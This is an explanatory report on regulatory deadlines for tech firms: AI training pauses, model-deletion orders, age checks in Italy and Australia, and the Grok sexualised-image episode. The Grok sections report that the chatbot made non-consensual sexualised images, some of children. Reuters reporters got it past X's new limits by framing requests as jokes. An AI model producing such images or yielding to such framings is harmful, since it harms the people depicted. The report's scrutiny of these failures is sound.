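| Ireland and X | Court action from August to September 2024, then a permanent halt | X gave up training on the disputed posts | No public term required X to withdraw or retrain its model |
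| Brazil and Meta | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | Direct notices to users, a simpler objection form, no data from under-18s | No order to delete or retrain a model |
| South Korea and DeepSeek | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | An end to certain data transfers, a training opt-out, an age check, a Korean privacy notice | The regulator recommended destroying the prompts already transferred |

Meta planned to train its language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from across the European Union, but agreed to wait after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority. During the pause, the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which the Board issued in December 2024. Meta later resumed. In both the original and revised plans, it relied on legitimate interest, so an adult's public posts went into the training data unless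 that person objected. Christakis, writing for Cross-Border Data Forum, judged that the conditions under which Meta resumed "bore little resemblance to its original proposal", which overstates the change on this central point.

X was harder to stop because it had been training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts since May 2024. In August, the Irish Commission made an urgent application to the High Court, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X soon agreed to stop and made that commitment permanent in September, which ended the case without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The Commission opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

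Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted within a week of Meta's new privacy policy taking effect. It suspended the part that allowed AI training and set a fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day Meta failed to comply. The fine was trivial for Meta, but the suspension mattered, and the company switched off some of its AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The ANPD lifted the order after 59 days, once Meta had accepted a plan to notify people first and wait before training on their data. Users and non-users could both object, but Meta did not have to ask for consent.

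DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, withdrew its chatbot from South Korean app stores on the recommendation of the country's privacy commission, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed to a cloud company in China affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped the transfers in April, and downloads resumed later that month. Italy had blocked DeepSeek at the start of 2025, and that ban was still in place in March 2026 because the company had not engaged with the Italian authority. The difference suggests that the length of a pause depends as much on the company's willingness to deal with the regulator as on how hard the problem is to fix.

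### What an opt-out leaves alone

None of the four cases ended with a finding that the company must ask people before training on their data, and in three of them the remedy included an opt-out. Companies offer opt-outs because adding one is mostly work on web pages and databases and doesn't require changing a model. The company puts up a form, records each refusal against an account, and leaves that account's posts out the next time it assembles training data. OpenAI launched its objection form for Italy within 19 days.

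But the default stays the same, and it determines what happens to most people's data. Few people go past the first window of a cookie banner, and objecting to AI training takes more than a second click. They have to learn that the training is happening, find the form and fill it in, and someone without an account may never hear of it. Even those who object usually protect only their own posts, not what friends write about them or the photos friends share.

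As with OpenAI's form, an opt-out leaves an existing model unchanged, since completely removing one person's posts would mean retraining the model without them. It therefore matters a lot when a regulator steps in. Ireland avoided this problem with Meta because it acted before training began. With X, it could stop further use of the posts, but the public terms did not require changes to Grok itself.

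### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have gone further, against much smaller systems. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had misled people about the face recognition feature and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. The FTC's final order, in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with improperly obtained data.

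In March 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The agency alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had a similar period of a few months to delete the data and any algorithms built from it.

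These orders answer the objection to opt-outs, because the company loses what it gained from the data. A deadline of about three months was realistic, since deleting a file takes minutes and most of the time is spent tracing which systems used the data. The companies could also bear the loss, because Everalbum had already closed its photo app in 2020 and WW's main business did not depend on Kurbo's algorithms. The same order would require a company whose main product is one large model trained on much of the public web to withdraw that product and pay to train a replacement. None of the regulators in Ireland, Brazil or South Korea asked for that.

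## How well do age checks ordered at short notice work?

Companies resist an order to keep children out less than an order to delete a model, because it leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. Regulators have therefore often allowed only weeks for it, but the results are weaker than these short deadlines suggest. In Australia, where researchers have measured the results most closely, about seven in ten children who had a social media account before an age limit took effect still had one three months later.

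### Three ways to check an age

The quickest age check is an age gate, which asks users for their date of birth. Less than three weeks after an order in January 2021, TikTok asked every user in Italy for theirs, and OpenAI added an age gate to ChatGPT within 17 days of Italy's list of demands in April 2023. An age gate collects only a date, so it barely affects users' privacy, but it stops only the children who answer truthfully. In a penalty case against TikTok, whose minimum age is 13, the ICO estimated that 1.1 to 1.4 million British children under 13 had accounts in 2020, or 11% to 14% of that age group.

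A platform can also infer age from behaviour, such as which accounts a person follows or when they are online. Users don't have to show a document, but the company has to analyse all of them, including adults, and this type of age check takes the longest to get working. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that some platforms were still rolling out such models three months after the country's age limit began. Other platforms' models seemed to need months to flag a child's account with confidence.

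Verification by document or face usually relies on an outside firm such as Yoti or Persona. A company can add it within weeks of choosing a supplier, though OpenAI took more than five months in Italy, partly because it had to settle on a method. It is the most intrusive of the three types of check, since users hand over an identity document or an image of their face. A document reliably shows a user's age unless a child borrows somebody else's. Face estimates are much less reliable near the age limit. OpenAI puts Yoti's average error at 1.79 years, which is enough to make many 15-year-olds look 16. Requiring an estimated age well above the limit lets fewer children through, but the platform then has to ask more young adults for a document.

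Repeated attempts raise the chance that a face check wrongly passes an underage child. Suppose a 15-year-old has a one in ten chance of passing on each independent attempt. The chance of passing at least once is 41% after five attempts and 92% after 24. Real attempts with the same face are not independent, but a child can vary them by changing the lighting or putting on make-up. Suppliers of these checks generally recommend no more than five attempts, and eSafety found platforms allowing more than ten. Julie Inman Grant, who heads the regulator, told FBC News that one platform had allowed an average of 24 a day before it reversed the practice.

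### TikTok in Italy

In January 2021 a ten-year-old girl from Palermo died, apparently while attempting a breath-holding challenge from social media. Italy's Garante had already raised concerns with TikTok in December. After the girl's death, it barred the company from processing the data of any user whose age it could not establish with "absolute certainty", according to Reuters (2021). South China Morning Post's *TikTok reviews Italian watchdog's order to block accounts* reported that the order would last at least until 15 February.

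TikTok told the Garante that from 9 February it would block every Italian user until they re-entered their date of birth, and would remove anyone who turned out to be under 13. By 21 April it had asked more than 12.5 million people for their date of birth and removed more than 500,000 accounts, or about 4%, according to All Global News' *TikTok Removes Over 500,000 Accounts in Italy Following Data Protection Intervention*.

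TikTok removed many accounts in ten weeks, but a typed birth date cannot establish a user's age with certainty. A child who had lied when signing up could lie again. The Garante still let TikTok rely on typed dates, as it would let OpenAI do two years later. The accounts removed presumably belonged to people who gave their real age, plus some who mistyped it, and it is unclear how many belonged to children under 13. Reuters (2021) reported that in May 2021 the Garante called the results "significant, but not yet sufficient" and asked TikTok to cancel under-13s' accounts within 48 hours.

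TikTok has since added behavioural signals and trained its moderators to look for young children. TikTok (2026) reported in January that it was removing around 6 million underage accounts a month worldwide. Detection must have improved a great deal to reach that number, but so many monthly removals also mean that many underage users are still getting in, some of them probably the same children coming back.

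### Accounts and children in Australia

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Parliament passed it a year before it took effect on 10 December 2025, so the industry had far longer to prepare than TikTok did in Italy. But the regulator did not publish its guidance until September. Just over a month before the law took effect, it told nine platforms that it considered them covered, according to eSafety's *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*.

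The regulator, eSafety, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. In its March report, it warned against reading too much into that figure, because many children have several accounts and some of the 4.7 million were dormant. By then, platforms had blocked just over 300,000 more.

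Surveys of children give a different picture. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule and again three to four months after it began:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
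| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent being aware of it (share of children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the rule but not afterwards. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform without their own account, and only 3% had stopped. Another 5% had acquired an account in the meantime. A separate survey of 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, found that 61% of earlier users had kept an active account, according to ProPakistani's *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban* (2026).

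Parents reported a bigger change. In the regulator's survey of 898 parents in early 2026, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The age ranges differ slightly, and parents had also become less aware of what their children were doing, so some probably thought their child's account had been removed when it had not.

The children who kept accounts mostly did so without any trick. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said the age check had got their age wrong. They could give more than one reason. The regulator found several design choices that made it easier to keep an account. At least one platform invited users who had already declared themselves under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. When a child entered their true date of birth, some platforms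 blocked them for only a few hours, after which they could try an earlier date. Parents who reported an account sometimes had to prove that they were the parent, in one example with a letter from a lawyer.

### VPNs, borrowed accounts and other sites

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that only 2% to 3% of those under 16 had used a virtual private network (VPN) or similar service to reach a restricted platform. A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country. Fake accounts (15% to 19%) and other people's accounts (9% to 29%) were much more common.

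In Britain, pornography sites have had to check visitors' ages since July 2025 under the Online Safety Act. Barnes and colleagues cite reports that some VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000%. They also cite a fall of 30% to 50% in access to pornographic sites, a much larger effect than any seen in Australia. A site that checks every visitor gives people a reason to avoid the check, whereas half the Australian children who kept accounts had never faced one. Low VPN use is therefore poor evidence that an age rule is working.

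The fall in the British figures does not show how many fewer children watched pornography, because it includes adults who did not want to show a document and people who came back through a VPN, who would normally no longer be counted as British. Visitors can also move to a site that ignores the law. More than a year after the duty began, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, was still finding such sites. In September it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information, and announced at the same time that the site had now introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

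In Australia the movement was smaller and partly towards other restricted platforms. The share of children using Reddit, which is restricted, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator did not treat as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The children also played online games more often. eSafety cautions that some of this may be ordinary fluctuation. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, and in Barnes and colleagues' sample, more adolescents reported a decrease in time spent with AI companions than an increase.

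### Chatbots

The longest-running chatbot case concerns Replika, an app that offers a customised virtual friend. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended it in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children, and fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). Luka had said that minors were not allowed, but before the suspension it had no way of checking. The order led Luka to introduce an age check, but the check was still inadequate after two years. EDPB's *AI*, the European Data Protection Board's notice of the fine, reports that technical tests found several deficiencies. Garante's *AI*, the authority's press release on the case, notes a pending court challenge to the decision and announces a new investigation into how Luka trained the model.

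Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, set its own deadline. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, after lawsuits accusing it of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also reports growing pressure from lawmakers. Until the ban took effect, teenagers were limited to two hours a day, and the company planned to lower that limit in steps. It offered them tools for making videos and stories in place of open-ended chat.

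Ending open-ended chats for teenagers went further than most age measures, because chatting was the product's purpose. It was also simpler than making the chatbot safe for a 14-year-old, which might have taken far longer than four weeks. But it depended on working out which users were teenagers, since any teenager the company mistakes for an adult can still use open-ended chat. Character.AI combined its own age model with checks by Persona, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about that process the day after the announcement. Australia's eSafety lists the restriction as in force in its guide to the app.

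In January 2026, OpenAI began inferring which ChatGPT accounts probably belong to under-18s so that it could apply extra safeguards against sensitive content, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI already applied these safeguards to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, noted that seven lawsuits in 2025 had alleged that ChatGPT caused psychological harm.

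Adults were soon placed in the teenage version and had to confirm their age through Persona, in some cases with an official document or a selfie video, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to complain, so complaints are a bad guide to how often it makes this error, which matters more for safety.

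### Did children come to less harm?

So far there is little sign that Australia's age rule has reduced harm to children. The Australian regulator saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts in January and February 2026, compared with a year earlier. Complaints are a rough measure, since some children may have kept quiet for fear of losing an account. But most children surveyed also reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% thought the rule had had no effect on them.

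Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect on social media use by comparing adolescents just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over 16, whom it doesn't. The two groups should otherwise be alike in most respects, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would point to the law. They found none, but only 87 participants were close enough to the threshold for the main test. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, too wide to rule out a large effect either way. Their simpler before-and-after figures leave room for a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

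None of this shows whether keeping children off social media would help them, because most of them stayed on. Even a well-enforced rule might do little for the average child's mental health. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that research reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health, though they accept that it can expose young adolescents to harm. The most encouraging change in Australia was in what children and parents saw as normal. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out (36%, down from 43%), and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed (17%, down from 23%). If these changes last, they could matter more than the removals.

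### Why regulators ask for age checks first

An age check is much easier to inspect than a recommendation algorithm, because an official can open an account with a child's date of birth and note what happens, without any help from the company. Platforms can also count the accounts they remove. Australia's regulator sent its first formal requests for information the day after the rule took effect, and five weeks later it could publish a total in the millions.

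Age checks appeal to companies mainly because they sit at the entrance to the service, so engineers don't have to change the feed, the advertising system or the AI model behind it. Adults also bring in revenue as before. On the five-level scale of how far a demand reaches into a company, an age check is an access limit, the third level. But any child who gets past the check still faces the same risks. Three years after TikTok asked its Italian users their age again, Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million for inadequate checks on content that could harm young or vulnerable people, according to GigaLaw's *Italy's Competition Watchdog Fines TikTok $11M for Failing to Protect Children*.

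An age check is also easier to order than to enforce. To win in court, the Australian regulator must prove that a platform's systems were inadequate, not just that children still have accounts. It opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on action by mid-2026. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and add new powers to demand documents, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). In late October, more than ten months after the rule began, the commissioner was still using those powers to prepare her case, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

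The regulator got faster results when it complained about particular faults. Some platforms then capped the number of face checks a user could attempt, and some made the form for reporting a child's account easier to find. Companies can make changes like these in days or weeks, and a regulator can check them as easily as it can check that a birth-date screen exists.

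## What did governments get when they told X to fix Grok within days?

An age check doesn't change the product behind it. In January 2026, several governments asked for something harder when they gave Elon Musk's company xAI days to change what pictures its chatbot, Grok, would make. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph and the result would appear publicly.

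On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent. Many users had Grok edit photos to show women, and some children, in bikinis or sexual poses without their consent. Demand for these images rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

### Counting the images

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 4.4 million, or about 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

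The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from roughly the same period. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, that scales up to about 3 million of 4.6 million images. A third group, AI Forensics, put the share in between. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

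The shares differ largely because the definitions differ. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it treated swimwear as sexualised. Its figure for children is the least certain, since CCDH scaled up 101 images in the sample to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

These methods classified pictures by what they showed, so they could not tell whether the person in a picture was real or had consented. A picture like Musk's, which its subject was happy to share, would count towards CCDH's total. But this matters little given the volume. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according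 to Conger and colleagues.

### The deadlines

X at first treated the problem as one of user behaviour. Its statement at the start of January, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but did not promise to change Grok.

On 2 January, India's technology ministry ordered X to stop the creation and spread of the images at once, audit how Grok processes prompts and generates pictures, and suspend or delete offenders' accounts. X had 72 hours to send a detailed report on what it had done. It asked for two more days, got them, and replied on 7 January. The reply was long and listed X's existing rules on taking content down, but officials found that it lacked both details of specific enforcement and a plan for future safeguards (Sinha, 2026, *India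 Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

According to Sinha, X had reportedly deleted accounts and images by 10 January, and Indian officials said the platform had "accepted its mistake". X could delete accounts within days, but a serious audit of an image system would probably take weeks, and a company with three days to respond will send the documents it already has. India did have a strong threat available, because it can strip a platform of safe harbour, the legal immunity for what users post, and had often threatened to do so. Sinha thought India's tone was unusually measured this time because the Trump administration opposes content regulation and Musk is politically connected.

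In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain the steps it had taken to protect British users, but set no deadline for fixing Grok. X answered on time. Ofcom assessed the evidence over the weekend and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation had no end date.

Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok instead. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, judged both responses insufficient, and restricted Grok on 11 January. Indonesia had announced a temporary block a day earlier (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, Fortune).

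California was the last to write, on 16 January, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop immediately and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking. The order covered creating or helping to create sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and any sexual image of a minor, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). X had already announced its main fixes. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reported that Bonta welcomed the fixes in the letter but still ordered the company to stop.

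### What X changed

X made its first two rounds of changes within a fortnight of India's notice. A later one followed from Ofcom's investigation. On the five-level scale, they fall as follows:

| Date (2026) | Change | Level | What it left possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users can make images through Grok's X account | 3: access limit | Paying users could request the same images |
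| 14 January | Grok's X account no longer edits photos of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | 4: technical system, though narrowly | Similar edits with other clothing; Grok's app and website |
| 14 January | Users cannot generate people in bikinis, underwear and the like where this is illegal | 3: access limit | The same images everywhere else |
| By October | Accounts that have not passed an age check can no longer reach age-gated pornography on X | 3: access limit | Everything an adult account can do |

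Some outlets date the first change to 9 January. Either way, it came at the end of Ofcom's four-day deadline, and the second round of changes came after two Asian countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. The timing suggests that government pressure mattered, although victims and the press were also criticising X throughout.

X could add the paywall quickly because it already knew which users paid. The paywall sharply reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but it also made the faulty function a benefit of subscribing. In a statement on 14 January, X called it an "extra layer of protection", as reported in Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The claim has some merit, since a subscriber who breaks the law is easier to trace than an anonymous free user, but this does nothing for the person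 in the photograph.

The editing limit required the deepest change to the product, because the system now had to recognise forbidden requests and block them. It seems to have blocked them by type of clothing. Conger and colleagues found that in the following week Grok on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule based on consent would have covered all of these requests, but it's harder to build because a photo doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit.

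Blocking by country matches what national regulators can ask for. Ofcom pointed out that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X did not name the countries, though, and limited the block to places where making such images was illegal. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating or requesting them became a crime only on 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026). X may therefore have thought it did not have to apply the block in Britain in January.

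None of these changes removed what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children that CCDH had found in its sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. The number is small, but these were the most clearly illegal images, and an outside group had found them by sampling.

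Officials mostly welcomed the new limits. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The European Commission said only that it would assess them carefully. These reactions appear in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, which carries a Reuters investigation into whether the limits worked.

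### Nine reporters test the fix

Six men and three women who work for Reuters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and invented scenarios in which the person had not consented. One reporter described a shy colleague who would hate to see himself in a bikini and said the picture was for an office joke. Grok made the picture, then made two more after the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child.

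Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts from reporters (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the aim was to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, the reporters tried 43 more prompts, and Grok produced images for 29 (67%).

Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two batches, and xAI did not say. With samples this small, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if Grok's behaviour had not changed. The second batch is more damaging to X, despite its lower rate. The first began on the day X announced its limits and might have caught an unfinished rollout, but X no longer had that excuse two weeks later.

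The failures did not show a working safeguard either. Sometimes Grok gave no response or a generic error, and sometimes it drew a different, invented person. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times.

The reporters put identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none produced an image. These competitors already had safeguards that blocked such requests, which shows that the repair governments wanted from xAI was within reach. Part of the difficulty was probably commercial. xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content into its image models and used it as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General. A strict filter would have weakened that selling point and also blocked some harmless edits, such as a user's changes to their own beach photo.

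The reporters who tested Grok did not ask for nudity or sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so many of the pictures they got may fall outside the laws regulators were relying on, including those behind California's order, which concerned sexually explicit material. Thirty-five state attorneys general had asked xAI more broadly how it would prevent images showing people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses without their consent. Their question was closer to what victims objected to, but a letter has much less force than an order.

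### Why X improved and the chatbot did not

Grok's public account stopped flooding X with sexualized images, but the chatbot kept making them in private. X had applied the paywall and the editing limit only to the account, and Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content privately through Grok's separate app and website. A week after the announcement, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also noted reports that the standalone app was still undressing real people in images.

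By limiting Grok's account, X largely stopped the public harassment, which was a real gain. Tools for faking nude photos had existed for years, but none had been so easy to use or had a large social network attached. A woman whose altered picture appears under her own post, where her followers can see it, suffers a different harm from one whose picture stays on a stranger's phone. But pictures made in private can still be shared. The Reuters reporter who invented the shy colleague told Grok that he meant to share the result around the office.

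British law draws nearly the same line as X did. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that only interacts with one user at a time can fall outside all three. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could consider only whether xAI needed age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom therefore had no power to set a deadline for fixing the standalone service, which still had the fault.

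The ICO, the data protection regulator, may have more room to act, because privacy law applies to the photograph a user uploads even if no one else sees the resulting image. On the same day, the ICO opened an investigation into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

### The investigations after the deadlines

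Ofcom sent X its first legally binding requests for information a week after opening the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers examined X, and Grok on X, in February and March through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This let the regulator see what users saw.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had published no finding on the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports one repair that followed from the investigation. In certain circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could still open pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

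After that repair, Ofcom set aside its examination of X's duties to children, without clearing the company, and concentrated on illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. It can then order specific steps and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, it can ask a court to block the site in Britain. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

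Six days later Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament that X was among the "good early examples" of companies changing their behaviour, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In May X made commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content, and its first quarterly report showed that it had met the agreed targets for reviewing users' reports faster. But Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled that content, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. Reviewing reports faster doesn't ensure that X removes the posts it should.

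The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to find and reduce the risks their services create. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also investigating whether X should have sent it a special risk report before switching the functions on, when a safeguard would have been easiest to add. By early December the Commission had not reached a decision. In a separate case over X's blue checkmarks, it had approved an action plan in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

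X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them mentions Grok as a risk, according to Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If a platform may choose which of its services to assess, it can leave out the riskiest one.

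She also found that X's reports treated the protection of children mainly as a matter of age checks. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item" because it said its controls were managing the problem. This weakens the idea that including Grok in those reports would have been enough, since X might well have rated it low risk too. Vergnolle also points to thin staffing. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, which would help explain why xAI had so little to offer when governments gave it days.

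X says publicly that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that users who prompt illegal content are responsible for it. When Reuters sent detailed questions about the pictures Grok was still making, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". Neither company has publicly explained why rival systems blocked requests that Grok fulfilled.

The European Union has since banned AI nudification tools, effective early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition is the best answer while the Commission has not yet enforced the rules that already applied to X.

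## What happens when the deadline is for structural change?

X limited Grok's image editing within days because it only had to block certain requests to one account. Governments have also set deadlines for companies to change who owns them, how they make money or how their services work. These changes took much longer and often fell short of the original demand.

| Case | Time allowed | Time taken | Result |
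|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards, EU | 2 days to argue against a suspension | 2 days to suspend, 15 weeks to a binding withdrawal | No rewards scheme in the EU |
| X's checkmark, advertising archive and data access, EU | 60 and 90 working days to propose remedies | 7 months to an accepted plan | A plan that X still had to carry out |
| Meta's "pay or consent" model, EU | 60 days | About 9 months | A free option with less personalised ads |
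| Apple's payment rules, EU | 60 days | 17 months | New fees, still charged on outside purchases |
| TikTok's US business | 270 days | 21 months | Majority sale, with ByteDance keeping 19.9% |
| Didi, China | No published date | 18 months | New sign-ups again, after a fine and a delisting |

The times run from the law, decision or order that started each clock. Several of the disputes were already years old by then.

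### Two days for TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched a slimmed-down app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The European Commission feared that the scheme would be addictive, especially for children. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and TikTok had not shown the Commission an assessment.

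On 22 April the Commission opened a formal case and said it intended to suspend the scheme across the Union. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against this, and suspended the scheme itself that day. On 5 August the Commission closed the case by making binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the scheme from the Union permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

The Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive, because TikTok had little reason to fight. The scheme was a few weeks old and ran in two countries, and dropping it left the main app unchanged. The main app has been much harder to change. In February 2024 the Commission opened a case that covered its addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, and took two years to reach preliminary findings. Those features keep people watching, and TikTok sells their attention to advertisers.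 The company, the law and the worry about addiction were the same in both cases, but the Commission used its urgent powers only against the rewards. TikTok would surely have resisted harder if the Commission had used them against the scrolling.

### The Digital Services Act at its ordinary pace

The case over X's blue checkmark shows how long enforcing the Act takes without urgent powers. Twitter (now X) used to give the checkmark to accounts whose identity it had verified, but since late 2022 anyone has been able to buy one. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. It found that the paid checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, that X's public ad archive lacked important information, and that X obstructed researchers who were entitled to its public data.

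X's deadlines required it only to propose changes. It had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and the data. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission another month to decide. A decision was therefore due around June 2026, and MediaPost reported that the Commission approved a plan on 15 July, so X hardly overran. Most of the delay came from the two years before the decision that set these deadlines. The repairs come after the approval, and an independent auditor must check them.

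Simple changes can take as long as structural ones. In November 2026 Meta settled a case and avoided a fine by agreeing to let people in the EU report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had opened an investigation covering Meta's reporting tools in April 2024 and provisionally found them too cumbersome in October 2025. Shortening a reporting form is probably a few weeks' work, but Meta lost nothing by waiting until a fine was close.

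### Apple and the price of leaving the App Store

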